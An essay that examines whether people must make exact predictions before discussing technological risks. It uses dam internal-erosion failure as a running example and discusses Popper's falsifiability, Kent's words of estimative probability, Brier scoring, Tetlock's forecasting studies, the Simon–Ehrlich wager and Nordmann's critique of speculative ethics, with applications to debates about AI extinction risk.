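# Demanding exact predictions before discussing technological risk

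## What the standard asks for

The exact-prediction standard is the rule that a person may discuss a technology's hazards only if she can state exactly what will happen under a named condition. The rule has no established name, so this one is used for convenience. It comes up mostly in arguments over technologies that are unbuilt or in early development, such as nuclear weapons in the 1930s, nanotechnology around 2000, and advanced AI now. When someone warns of a disaster, someone else replies that nobody knows what the technology will do, and that the warning is science fiction until the first person can say precisely what will happen.

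Few people would insist on an exact prediction before discussing a technological risk, but many ask for something close to it, such as a test, a probability, or an account of how the harm would happen. These are different demands, and a debate goes badly when one side answers a demand that the other never made. Dams are a useful example for showing the differences because everybody agrees that some dams fail.

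Suppose an engineer finds a wet patch at the foot of a new embankment dam, a large bank of packed earth and rock. She suspects that water is leaking through the foundation. Water moving through soil can carry grains away, open a channel, widen it and eventually bring down the dam. Engineers call this internal erosion, or piping. FERC's *Internal Erosion* (2010), a training presentation from the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, describes it as one of the leading causes of embankment dam failure and says it can happen in normal operation, without a flood or earthquake. The engineer cannot predict the hour of failure, the shape of the breach or the number of deaths. Should she have to before she can raise her concern?

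### What she must state, how exactly, and before doing what

A prediction of harm can cover the outcome, the mechanism, the timing, the size of the harm and the probability. The engineer can specify the outcome (the dam fails) and the mechanism (piping, in which seeping water erodes the dam from within), and she can estimate the probability. She can give only wide ranges for the timing and size. The dam might fail next month or in twenty years, and the failure might kill nobody if the town gets a day's warning, or hundreds if the breach opens at night.

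Each item can be stated more or less exactly. "Within twenty years" and "at ten past three on 9 April" both give a time, but only the second meets the strict standard, which requires the same precision on the other items. No dam engineer could meet it, even for a dam that was visibly failing. Even someone who knew in advance exactly how the dam would breach could not predict the flood exactly. *Risk Exposure and Residual Risk Related to Dams* (2018), a fact sheet from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), explains that poor topographic maps, new buildings or a badly modelled bridge can drastically affect the accuracy of a model of where the water will go.

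Whether the standard is reasonable also depends on what it forbids her to do before she has her prediction. She might want to tell a colleague, pay for drilling, ask the owner to lower the reservoir, or get the regulator to order repairs. It is prudent to forbid ordering expensive repairs on a hunch, but forbidding her even to mention the wet patch defeats itself, because keeping quiet loses her best chance of ever getting the prediction she needs before she may speak. The evidence she lacks is underground, drilling costs money, and nobody will pay for it until she has told them why.

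A defender of the standard could let someone who suspects a dam is unsafe tell colleagues but not alarm the town. That is sometimes sensible, because false alarms do harm, but it abandons the idea of one bar for every response, as dam agencies did long ago. The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs many dams in the American West, concedes in its *Public Protection Guidelines Rationale* that a hard line between tolerable and intolerable risk would be difficult to define. It refers instead to "increasing justification to reduce or better understand the risks", so a suspicion too weak to justify repairs can still justify a closer look. *Big bang, low bar* (2023) proposes a further change, lowering the bar for taking a risk seriously as the possible damage grows, though how far depends on how burdensome each precaution is.

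### Hazard, risk and uncertainty

A hazard is something that could cause harm, whatever its likelihood. A risk is a hazard combined with the likelihood and severity of that harm. The leaking foundation is a hazard even before the engineer estimates anything, and she is talking about a risk once she says, however roughly, how probable a failure is and how bad it would be.

American dam regulators use this distinction when they rate a dam's "hazard potential." Hawaii DLNR's *Hazard Potential* explains that the rating covers the consequences of a failure, not the dam's condition or its likelihood of failing. A high rating generally means that people would die if the dam failed, and the Association of State Dam Safety Officials' *Roadmap to Reducing Dam Safety Risks* counts about 16,745 such dams in the United States as of 2025. A sound dam can move into the top class when people build houses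 below it, which FEMA calls hazard creep. A higher class often brings more frequent inspections and emergency plan updates. Officials therefore discuss, publish and act on thousands of hazards without predicting that any particular dam will fail.

A defender of the strict standard can fairly reply that dams have a long record of failures, while an unbuilt technology has none. Dam officials do have more evidence, but it doesn't give them exact predictions either.

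In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight observed that people use the word "risk" both for quantities they can measure and for things they cannot. He kept "risk" for the measurable kind and called the other kind "uncertainty". The difference matters in business because a firm that knows the odds over many ventures can treat its losses as a regular cost and plan around them. An insurer covering thousands of similar dams could come close to doing this. The engineer has one dam on one foundation, so a good part of her problem is uncertainty in Knight's sense.

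She can still put numbers on it. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Internal Erosion Risks for Embankments and Foundations* (2019) teaches engineers to represent internal erosion as an event tree, which breaks a failure into steps, and to estimate its probability. Take some invented figures for a given year:

- The foundation has a continuous flaw: 0.3.
- If it does, erosion starts: 0.1.
- If erosion starts, nothing in the dam stops it: 0.2.
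- If nothing stops it, the crew fails to notice and act in time: 0.25.

Multiplied together, these give 0.0015, or about 1 in 670. If her estimate for the flaw runs anywhere from 0.1 to 0.6, the answer runs from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 330. This range is based on judgement, and it is useful because it shows her what the drilling would be for.

Deep uncertainty is a harder condition. Uncertain Futures, a guide to decision methods, defines it as a situation in which the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the model that links actions to consequences, the probabilities to use in it, or which consequences matter and how much. The engineer, the owner and the town face deep uncertainty over a single dam if they cannot agree on whether this rock erodes at all, what the odds are, or how to weigh flooded farms against lost electricity. Specialists disagree about whether this requires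 special methods. According to Experts in Uncertainty's *Deep Uncertainty*, many analysts think that subjective probability with careful robustness checks is enough for most kinds of uncertainty, while others, often using Knight's vocabulary, hold that in some settings nobody can define the probabilities. Neither camp expects certainty. *Defining uncertainty*, a framework for people who build models for policy, counts as uncertainty any departure from "the unachievable ideal of completely deterministic knowledge". The strict standard requires that ideal before anyone may discuss a risk.

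### Conditions and kinds

"The dam will fail this decade" is an unconditional prediction. "If the owner fills the reservoir before anyone seals the foundation, the leak will carry soil away" is a conditional one. The conditional claim can be true even if the dam stands for two centuries, because the owner may seal the foundation first. Hazard ratings are also conditional. FEMA's *Federal Guidelines for Dam Safety* (2004) finds that the various classification systems in use all sort dams by the impact of a failure "should it occur".

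The exact-prediction standard is worded conditionally, so the engineer need not foresee what the owner will do, but this makes the standard less lenient than it seems. Knight pointed out that even physics, his model of an exact science, gets its exactness by simplifying. Its laws describe what would happen with all disturbing factors removed, and they never hold exactly in any particular case. People can use them because they are approximately true and users know how to allow for what they leave out.

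The engineer could use the same trick. She could say that if the foundation contains a seam of uniform sand exactly four centimetres wide, the water stands at exactly sixty metres, and nobody intervenes, then a breach will open after a certain number of hours. With a good enough model she might be right, but no real dam would meet those conditions. If she returned to the condition people care about, "if the owner fills the reservoir", she could no longer make an exact prediction. So the strict standard either accepts only predictions with conditions too specific to fit any real dam, or it excludes every warning about an actual one.

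Predicting one outcome also differs from predicting a range or kind of outcome. The philosopher Philip Brey (2012), in *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies*, wants ethicists to avoid idle speculation without concluding that they can say nothing. One option, which he calls the generic approach, is to consider only features that nearly every version of a technology will share. His example is nuclear energy, which people knew early on would produce radioactive waste however engineers developed it. They could say so without naming a reactor, a site or an amount of waste. Brey's alternative, the forecasting approach, is to project particular devices and uses, such as nanoparticles that deliver drugs to a chosen part of the body. This approach catches more problems but is more likely to be wrong, and Brey prefers it to the extent that the forecasts can be reliable. Most of the engineer's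 claims are of the generic kind.

### Three milder demands

**The standard may ask that the claim be testable.** Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make this demand of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. The three critics run an AI company, so they have a stake in the answer. They complain that a theory is unfalsifiable in practice if it makes predictions only about future superintelligent machines and none that anyone can check on earlier ones. The investor Marc Andreessen has also asked for a testable hypothesis. But Barnett and his co-authors say it would be unreasonable to demand direct evidence of an existing unfriendly superintelligence. They want early signs, which the engineer can supply. If she is right, the seepage should increase as the reservoir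 rises and may turn cloudy with soil. If it stays clear and steady when the reservoir is full, she should worry less.

**The standard can require that a claim carry a probability.** *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that forecasts more than ten years out are almost useless for policy, and questions whether governments should halt progress or divert effort over risks that nobody can quantify accurately. It compares such forecasts with insurers' tables, which rest on base rates, meaning how often such events have happened before. The post would hold back only government action. Sceptics aren't the only people who want numbers. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider wanted the UN's climate panel to attach probabilities, even highly uncertain ones, to its emissions scenarios, because leaving them out let people seize on the extremes. *Deep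 Uncertainty*, a set of course notes for CEVE 421/521, presents his case alongside that of the policy analyst Robert Lempert, who thinks that predicting the future and then picking the best policy is an inadequate approach under deep uncertainty.

This demand is easy to meet if any number will do. AI researchers give figures for "p(doom)", a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, although according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), there is no scientific way to determine the odds. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has given a 10–20% chance of human extinction from AI within three decades. The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* cites that figure and notes that there is no consensus on whether or how it might happen. Hinton's estimate has an outcome, a time window and a probability, but no agreed mechanism. By contrast,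 the engineer's 1 in 670 comes with its calculation, so a colleague can challenge the individual steps.

**The standard asks that the claim name a mechanism.** In 2023 the computer scientist Andrew Ng said he was struggling to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction and asked his audience for their thoughts, according to Fox Business' *Coursera co-founder Andrew Ng argues AI poses no ‘meaningful risk’*. In his own letter that year, *Existential risk I don't get it*, he endorsed Andreessen's point that new technologies set off moral panics (people once thought elevators caused brain fever) but still called for a conversation about the risk.

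Michael Nielsen, a physicist who takes the danger from AI seriously, agrees in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) that it is reasonable to demand a detailed argument. He writes that when Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein approached President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons, they brought claims about which materials would be fissionable and how a runaway reaction would follow. Nielsen's list includes no dates or casualty figures. He also thinks the demand is unusually hard to meet for a machine cleverer than people, because any route to disaster that a human can describe in detail did not take superhuman intelligence to find, a really convincing argument would probably lead people to avert the disaster, and decent people hesitate to publish instructions for causing a catastrophe. The engineer faces none of these difficulties, because her mechanism is described in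 the training slides.

So she passes all three of the milder tests and fails only the strict one, and it is hard to find anyone who defends the strict one in print. A RAND Corporation scientist came closest in Scientific American in 2025, when he wrote that his team's hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively" an extinction threat. That is a high bar, but he set it as a hypothesis for a research project, and the research involved discussing the hazard at length. A commenter on another forum post, *The basic argument for AI safety*, goes further in one respect, arguing that nobody can research artificial general intelligence before it exists and that governments can hardly regulate it when they do not know what it will be. That would rule out a good deal of research and regulation, but not conversation. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann objects to debating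 technologies that nobody has shown to be feasible, but his objection is about where moral attention should go, which is again a different complaint.

People who warn about AI mostly admit that they cannot meet the strict standard. "Nobody has a crystal ball," the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told a Canadian parliamentary committee, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. He then argued that because researchers disagree about the scenarios, public policy should invest in seeing further ahead and in avoiding the catastrophic ones.

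With the strict form set aside, these are the questions on which the serious views divide:

- Does a theory about a future hazard have to predict something that people can check today?
- Is attention to distant technologies taken away from harms that are already here?
- Can anyone foresee the effects of a new technology, and if so, only their kind or also their particulars?
- Does added detail make a warning more reliable, or just more persuasive?
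- How often have inexact warnings turned out to be right?
- How much proof should people need before they talk, pay for research, or regulate?

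## The case for testable predictions

People who ask for precise predictions usually have a good reason. If a claim fits whatever happens, nobody can find out that it is wrong. In *Science* (1957), a lecture he gave in Cambridge in 1953, the philosopher Karl Popper recalls how he came to this view in Vienna in 1919. While helping the psychologist Alfred Adler with social work among children, he described a case that did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler explained it easily, though he had never seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that Adler would presumably now add this case to that experience.

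Popper worried that Adler's theory could explain anything. His example was one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who dies trying to save the child. On Adler's theory, both men feel inferior, so the murderer needs to prove that he dares to commit a crime, and the rescuer that he dares to attempt a rescue. Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that starlight bends as it passes the sun, so stars near the sun should look slightly out of place. Astronomers could photograph those stars during an eclipse and again at night, then measure the difference. If they had found no shift, Einstein would have been wrong. Popper concluded that a confirmation counts only when it comes from a risky prediction, one that people who did not already accept the theory would expect to fail. He also held that a theory is better the more it rules out.

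A rough prediction can meet Popper's standard. He says in the same lecture that a lack of exactness was not what bothered him about Adler, Freud and Marx. He wanted theories that observations could show to be wrong. "When the owner fills the reservoir, the seepage will increase" contains no figures, but a month of readings could refute it. Popper also wanted people to agree beforehand which observations would count against a theory, since otherwise they can explain any failure away. He thought Marx's followers did this when events contradicted Marx's early, testable account of the coming revolution. They reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make the two agree.

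In a 1948 address, *Prediction and Prophecy in the Social Sciences*, Popper also criticized Marx for making unconditional prophecies about history. Scientific predictions are normally conditional: if you heat the water in a kettle enough, it will boil. Astronomers can forecast eclipses centuries ahead without conditions only because the solar system repeats itself and very little from outside disturbs it, which isn't true of societies. An economist can warn a government that it cannot put tariffs on food and also lower the cost of living, but no science lets her predict what society will look like in a hundred years. This is partly because, as Popper argued elsewhere, nobody can know today what people will only discover later. By this test, "AI will kill everyone" and "AI will make everyone rich" are both prophecies unless they come with conditions.

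### Andreessen's questions

Marc Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, put Popper's challenge to people who fear that AI will wipe out humanity. Andreessen co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which backed 18 AI start-ups in 2022 and at least ten more in 2023, according to TIME. He stands to lose money if governments act on the warnings, which is a reason to read him carefully. He also judges his opponents by their financial interests, writing that anyone who takes a salary or a grant to foster panic about AI is probably an opportunist.

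He calls the doomers' position "non-scientific" and asks what their testable hypothesis is, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that a danger zone was getting close. He says these questions go mostly unanswered, apart from the retort that he can't prove a catastrophe won't happen. He thinks people are using the mere fact that nobody can rule one out to justify proposals ranging from a ban on AI development to air strikes on data centres.

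The demand for testable predictions has merit. Nobody can rule out catastrophe from any powerful technology, including those that would save lives, so "you can't prove it won't happen" doesn't help a government choose which to restrict. If no observation could count against the fear, the government would also never have evidence to justify lifting a ban. Of the three questions, the one about the danger zone is the most useful because people can answer it without predicting the disaster. For example, a dam engineer can't say when a dam will fail, but she knows which changes in seepage should worry her.

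Andreessen does less well by his own standard. He writes that AI has no goals and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster, but he names no finding that would change his mind. He also writes that technology "doesn't destroy jobs and never will", which is a prophecy in Popper's sense. He accepts one of the five risks he discusses, that AI will make it easier for bad people to do bad things, but calls it in some sense a tautology. A tautology is true whatever happens, so it fails Popper's test more completely than any forecast of doom, yet Andreessen is right to discuss the risk anyway.

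### What a vague warning costs

In March 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellite states that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Yugoslavia's communist government had broken with Moscow. Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that produced the estimate, recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the chairman, who had thought it meant much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues on the board what odds they had meant. The lowest answer was 20 to 80 and the highest was 80 to 20.

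The misunderstanding with the State Department was serious, since a government might reasonably prepare for war at 80 per cent but only keep watch at 20. But Kent was more shaken to learn that the board members had misunderstood one another. They had revised and approved the sentence together, but because the phrase was vague, they had not noticed that they disagreed about the probability, which was what the reader needed to know. It was the board's twenty-ninth estimate, and he wondered how many of the earlier ones had the same problem. The same misunderstanding can easily occur when a hundred scientists sign a statement that a technology "could pose a serious threat".

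Kent's remedy was a chart that assigned numbers to a few phrases. For example, "almost certain" meant 93 per cent, give or take about 6 points, and "probable" meant 75 per cent, give or take about 12. The chart's history is awkward for anyone who wants exactness. Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, began with eleven grades of likelihood, but their evidence could not support such fine distinctions and readers would have missed them anyway, so they settled for five. Some colleagues, whom Kent called the poets, still objected, and one accused him of giving language a bogus precision.

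He also wanted readers to understand that an event described as unlikely in an estimate still had about one chance in four. He noted that a 30 per cent chance is highly significant when the matter is important, and that calling it "improbable" will probably make it sound smaller than the writer intends. Vague language can therefore hurt the people giving a warning as well as the people who doubt it, since an official who hears "unlikely" and relaxes may have misread a forecast that should have worried him.

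### Keeping score

Numbers also let people check who has been right. In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a way to grade probability forecasts. In its simplest form, for an event that either happens or does not, the Brier score is

(p − o)²

where p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible one scores 1, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25 every time.

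No attack on Yugoslavia came in 1951. Kent's 65 per cent therefore scores 0.65², or about 0.42, which is poor because lower scores are better. "Serious possibility" cannot be scored because it doesn't specify a probability. It would score 0.04 using the lowest board member's 20 per cent, and 0.64 using the highest member's 80 per cent. Afterwards, everyone who had approved the phrase could remember having meant the lower figure.

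The rule also rewards honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of an event is q but announces p. Her expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). She can't change the second term, and the first is zero only if she announces what she believes. If she thinks the chance is 65 per cent and says so, she expects a score of about 0.23. If she inflates it to 90 per cent to get attention, she expects 0.29. This gives people who think experts exaggerate dangers, or play them down to please an employer, a reason to favour the rule.

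The psychologist Philip Tetlock applied this kind of scoring to people who comment or advise on politics and economics for a living. From the mid-1980s he collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 of them, and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). A typical question offered three possible futures, such as more military spending, less, or about the same, and the expert divided 100 per cent among them. Tetlock checked whether events the experts called 70 per cent likely happened about 70 per cent of the time, and whether the experts gave higher probabilities to what did happen than to what didn't.

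As a group, the experts did little or no better than someone who assigns each of three outcomes a one-in-three chance, and simple extrapolations from past trends beat them. In their own subjects, specialists did about as well as informed outsiders. Those who explained the world through one big idea did worse than those who drew on many. When the experts' predictions failed, they often said that they had almost been right, or that only the timing was off. Popper had heard similar explanations in Vienna. Nobody could have learned this from the experts' newspaper columns, because columnists rarely say anything definite enough to score.

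Scoring predictions can also identify skilled forecasters. IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, ran a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015, and Tetlock's team used Brier scores to pick out its best volunteers, whom he called superforecasters. Most of them kept forecasting well from one year to the next. But most of the questions were resolved within about a year, and Tetlock has written that in his earlier study the experts' accuracy fell towards chance by around five years ahead. People who worry about a new technology are often asking about longer periods.

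Some exact forecasts about AI can now be checked as well, and some were badly wrong. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, asked superforecasters and AI specialists when an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The superforecasters gave about a 2 per cent chance of this happening by 2025, and the specialists about 9 per cent. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that standard. The forecasts' Brier scores are about 0.96 and 0.83, worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50 per cent would have received.

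Events with a 9 per cent chance happen about one time in eleven, so this result alone does not prove that the specialists were bad forecasters. But both groups also underestimated progress on other AI tests in the same tournament, which makes bad luck a less likely explanation. To their credit, they gave numbers and a date, so their forecasts can be checked. Plenty of people in 2022 thought that AI was years away from serious mathematics but left no record by which to judge them.

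### The Simon–Ehrlich wager

The biologist Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by declaring that the battle to feed humanity was over and that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did. Famines did kill people in that decade, but far fewer than he predicted. Because Ehrlich had named a decade and a rough number, his prediction was open to refutation in the way Karl Popper wanted.

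The economist Julian Simon thought Ehrlich was fundamentally wrong. When a resource runs short, its price rises, and people look for more of it, use less, or find a substitute. Simon therefore expected raw materials to get cheaper in the long run. In 1980 he offered to bet on it and let his opponents choose the materials. Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. On paper, they bought $200 worth of each, $1,000 in all, at the prices of 29 September 1980. Ten years later, Simon would pay them any increase in the inflation-adjusted price of the same quantities, and they would pay him any decrease.

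Over those ten years the world's population grew by more than 800 million. Ehrlich expected population growth to drive prices up, but all five metals were cheaper after inflation. Together they had lost more than half their real value, and in October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07 to settle the bet.

The wager was an admirable way to settle an argument. Both sides had agreed on the materials, the dates and the sums, and nobody could reinterpret the result. But 1980 was a good year to bet on falling prices, since it came at the end of a decade of commodity booms. Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, reran the wager over other ten-year periods since 1900 and found that Ehrlich's side would have won most of them. This doesn't vindicate *The Population Bomb*, since metal prices can rise for years without a famine. It does make Simon's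 win weaker evidence for his theory than his admirers thought, because he could have lost the same bet in another decade.

Simon and Ehrlich never agreed on a second bet. In 1995 Ehrlich and Stephen Schneider, the climate scientist who later wanted probabilities on emissions scenarios, offered to bet on fifteen trends, including global temperature and the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. Simon refused because these were environmental conditions and he wanted to bet on how well people lived. Each man was willing to make exact predictions, but they could not agree on which ones would settle their argument. The same difficulty arises whenever somebody demands a testable claim about a large and distant harm. People can usually find something to measure, but it may be a poor stand-in for the harm.

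### May people discuss what they cannot test?

People who warn about a technology should say what would change their minds and give numbers where they can, but that doesn't mean they should keep quiet when they can't. Popper's criterion of testability separates science from everything else, but he says that failing it does not make a theory unimportant. He thought that nearly all scientific theories began as myths. For example, astrologers had long claimed that heavenly bodies influence events on earth, and Popper suggests that Galileo rejected the idea that the moon causes the tides because it resembled astrology. The astrologers' general theory was hopeless, but the moon does cause the tides, and Newton's explanation of them grew out of astrological lore.

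Untested ideas also become testable through discussion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes his view that scientists start from a problem, make a guess that goes beyond what they know, and then deduce consequences they can check. Someone has to state the guess before anyone can deduce its consequences. Barnett and his co-authors did some of this work when they criticised Yudkowsky and Soares, because they had to ask what to expect from today's AI systems if the theory were true. They could not have done so if everyone had agreed to ignore the book until it contained a testable hypothesis.

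Popper's test also applies unevenly to claims about danger. As the same encyclopedia entry explains, a single genuine counterexample refutes a universal statement such as "there is no perpetual motion machine". But no search, however long, can refute the statement that such a machine exists somewhere, because it might be in the next place people look. "Some use of this technology leads to catastrophe" has the same form as that second statement, so it will always look bad by Popper's criterion. "This technology will never cause a catastrophe" passes easily, but only a catastrophe would refute it. A person who only wanted to be scientific could therefore end up preferring reassurances to warnings because of their logical form. The person giving the warning can often fix this by adding conditions and dates, though seldom exact ones.

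Probabilities are even harder to refute. The engineer puts the dam's chance of failing in any given year at 0.15 per cent. Suppose a rival puts it at 0.01 per cent, and the dam then stands for a century with no repairs and no change in conditions. If the engineer was right, the chance of this outcome was 0.9985 to the power of 100, or about 86 per cent. If the rival was right, it was about 99 per cent. A hundred years without a failure therefore favour the rival by a ratio of only 1.15 to 1, although her figure is fifteen times lower. A failure in the second year would not have strictly refuted her either. Popper recognised this problem and answered that scientists have to decide in advance to treat some very improbable results as refutations. That works for coins and radioactive atoms, which supply thousands of results, but it is little help with a single dam.

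A critic can fairly object that discussing a risk without exact predictions holds people who warn of disaster to too low a standard. Someone who gives a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe can claim vindication if it happens and admit no error if it doesn't. But the critic can ask her to forecast smaller events that will be settled sooner, and score those forecasts. A bad record would be a good reason to give less weight to her 10 per cent estimate, though only to the extent that the smaller questions draw on the same knowledge as the large one.

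Popper's preference for bold theories suits science better than safety. Bold theories claim a great deal, and he accepted that this makes them less probable, since they can be wrong in more ways. The preference is sensible for a scientist choosing what to test next, because she learns something when a bold theory fails. But people living below a dam want to know what is likely to happen to them, and a precise theory that is probably false doesn't help them much.

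Kent urged his colleagues for years to use the same words for the same odds, but he also accepted some warnings without odds. He wanted analysts to choose a phrase from his chart wherever the evidence allowed. But he thought they had a duty to report some highly important matters even when they could say only that the thing was neither certain nor impossible. For these he reserved the word "possible", without "serious" or "distinct" before it, and hoped that readers would make contingency plans. He added that this would fail if analysts had already dulled their readers with many unimportant possibilities.

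## The case against speculating about distant technologies

Like Kent, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann worried about attention wasted on the wrong possibilities, but he was criticizing ethicists. In the 2000s, governments were paying for research on nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules, and studies of its ethics. Many ethicists used the opportunity to write about immortality, thought-reading brain implants and machines that could build almost anything molecule by molecule. In *If and Then* (2007), Nordmann called this speculative ethics. He argued that it relies on a trick of reasoning and draws attention away from existing technologies.

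He objects only to debates about technologies that would remove human limits altogether, which he considers theoretically possible at best. He is happy for people to discuss spectacles, Viagra and cosmetic surgery, which produce a particular effect on an otherwise limited human body, because anyone can have them today. He also has no objection to the debate over whether nanoparticles are toxic.

### From "if" to "then"

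Nordmann describes a speculative argument as one that begins with a technology that might be possible and ends with a problem that people must deal with now, without establishing that the technology will exist. In his clearest example, he accepts that if doctors could stop people ageing, everyone would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. But this easily turns into the claim that anyone who doubts that research can defeat ageing is complicit in murder. People who accept that second claim must support the research however unlikely it is to succeed, even though the first claim left open whether it would work.

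He calls this "foreshortening the conditional", and probabilities show what goes wrong. Suppose an outcome E can come about only if a condition C holds. Then

P(E) = P(C) × P(E | C)

where P(E | C) is the probability of E if C holds. Someone might give a cure for ageing a 2 per cent chance of arriving within fifty years, and think that if it does arrive, there is a 90 per cent chance that only the rich will get it. The chance of an immortal upper class is then 1.8 per cent. A person who foreshortens the conditional talks as if it were 90 per cent. Her conditional prediction may be perfectly sound, but it is a poor guide to what anyone should do this year.

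Nordmann collects examples of writers dropping the "if" from predictions. A 2006 Guardian article predicted routine brain implants and a life expectancy of 110 within thirty years. As evidence that this was not far-fetched, the article said that it was the most conservative of several scenarios that people were fiercely debating. Ethicists can add to this problem unintentionally. In *Mind the gap revisited*, Nordmann and Rip (2009) observe that the most visionary promoters of nanotechnology are the first to call for ethical study of its predicted uses, because serious discussion of a technology's dangers makes its promises look more credible.

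Other writers treat a hypothetical technology as an expected one by extrapolating a trend. Moore's law holds that the number of components on a computer chip doubles about every two years, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil extended the idea to technology in general. Nordmann points out that chip makers used Moore's law as a roadmap, so they helped to make it true. The trend in chips is therefore no reason to expect the same trend in medicine. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan argued more modestly that plumbing and agriculture were also attempts to transcend human nature, so enhancement would be nothing new. Nordmann replies that plumbing makes the world easier to live in but leaves people with the same limits.

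### What makes an "if" credible

Nordmann asks for some reason to believe that the condition could be met, not for an exact prediction. He calls something physically possible if it does not contradict the laws of nature, and technically possible if human beings can build it. Many things are physically possible even though nobody has any idea how to make them. *If and Then* criticizes promoters of nanotechnology for treating physical possibility as if it established technical possibility.

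According to *Against nanoethics*, a blog post about a meeting at which Nordmann spoke, he instead wanted an academy report on whether molecule-by-molecule manufacturing is a real possibility, and he wanted historians and statisticians to examine Kurzweil's curves. He did not ask for a date or a number of casualties. The engineer with the leaking dam would easily satisfy him, because everybody knows that water can carry soil away.

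However, judgements about what people can build do go out of date. Nordmann quotes the logician Alasdair Urquhart, who distinguished devices that people could physically construct from objects that exist only in a mathematical sense. Urquhart's example of the second kind was a Turing machine, an idealised computer, that could pass for a human in conversation, a test called the imitation game. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges holding five-minute text conversations picked a language model as the human 73 per cent of the time when it was told to adopt a persona. Urquhart was right that a mathematical proof of existence does not show how to build anything, but about twenty years later engineers had built his example, at least for five-minute conversations.

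Nordmann's model of a sensible debate is global warming. People first satisfied themselves that the trend was real or highly plausible, without assuming any new capability or scientific breakthrough, and then looked for ways to slow it. He adds that no one was calling for ethical consideration of life in a world under water. Governments have since come close to considering it. A treaty between Australia and Tuvalu, in force since 2024, lets Tuvaluans move to Australia and recognises that Tuvalu will remain a state despite the rising sea. This is consistent with Nordmann's rule, because the sea is certainly rising and the two governments could reasonably prepare even though nobody can predict the year a particular island will become uninhabitable.

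Nordmann also accuses the philosopher Nick Bostrom of shifting the burden of proof. Bostrom and Toby Ord had proposed a test for people who oppose making everyone cleverer. If these people would also oppose making everyone less clever, they seem to believe that human intelligence is already at its best level, and they should explain why. Nordmann replies that people who want society to act on global warming have to produce evidence, whereas Bostrom and Ord demand a justification from people who decline to prepare for an unknown future. He compares this to creationists asking biologists for absolute proof. The comparison is unfair, because the test is about whether greater intelligence would be good, and people can be biased towards the way things are on that question even if no one ever finds a way to increase intelligence.

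The charge has more force against a 2006 essay by Bostrom. He wrote that any picture of 2050 without human-level artificial intelligence makes a big assumption that could well be false, and that it is therefore important to consider the possibility of intelligent machines within fifty years. Nordmann objects that being unable to rule something out is not a sufficient reason to take it seriously. Andreessen made the same complaint about AI, and both are right on this point. But Bostrom was also right that a picture of 2050 without such machines is itself a forecast and needs a defence. The case for considering them no longer depends on being unable to rule them out. In *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, Lazar (2025) sees a non-trivial prospect of truly transformative AI within a decade, based on what existing systems can do and how they improved, which is the kind of evidence Nordmann asked for.

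Nordmann has another objection, which would apply even if the technology were on its way. He thinks some questions about enhanced human beings are unintelligible, because people cannot imagine themselves as something other than they are. He says there is no standpoint from which to judge whether humanity would be better off if more people were like Gandhi, so enthusiasts break a person down into functions and ask whether each could be stronger, faster or longer-lasting. He describes much of the writing about enhancement shrewdly, but this is the weakest of his arguments and does not extend far beyond that subject. People can understand what it would mean for a machine to disclose their thoughts, or for a factory to release a poison, without imagining a new kind of human being.

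### How scarce is concern?

The most widely repeated argument concerns attention. Nordmann writes that "ethical concern is a scarce resource" and that people should not waste it on incredible futures. By 2009, according to Nordmann and Rip, the ethics of nanotechnology had its own journal, at least ten books and more than a hundred papers and reports. They thought ethicists took too much interest in devices that would read thoughts and too little in deep-brain stimulation, which was already in use. In this treatment, surgeons place electrodes in a patient's brain. It can greatly help people with Parkinson's disease, but it can also alter moods and even personalities.

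The editors of a book on nanoethics argued that raising an irrelevant concern does less harm than being caught unprepared. Nordmann and Rip answer that this overlooks what else people could have done with the time they spent on irrelevant concerns. They also worry that frightening visions of the far future will damage the reputation of unrelated, ordinary work in nanoscience, such as antibacterial surfaces.

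Lazar rejects the idea that attention is a fixed sum as "wrong on every level". He thinks whether one cause takes attention from another is an empirical question, and for AI there is now some evidence. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran survey experiments, published in 2025, with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read headlines about AI catastrophes became more worried about catastrophes, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which still worried them more than catastrophes did.

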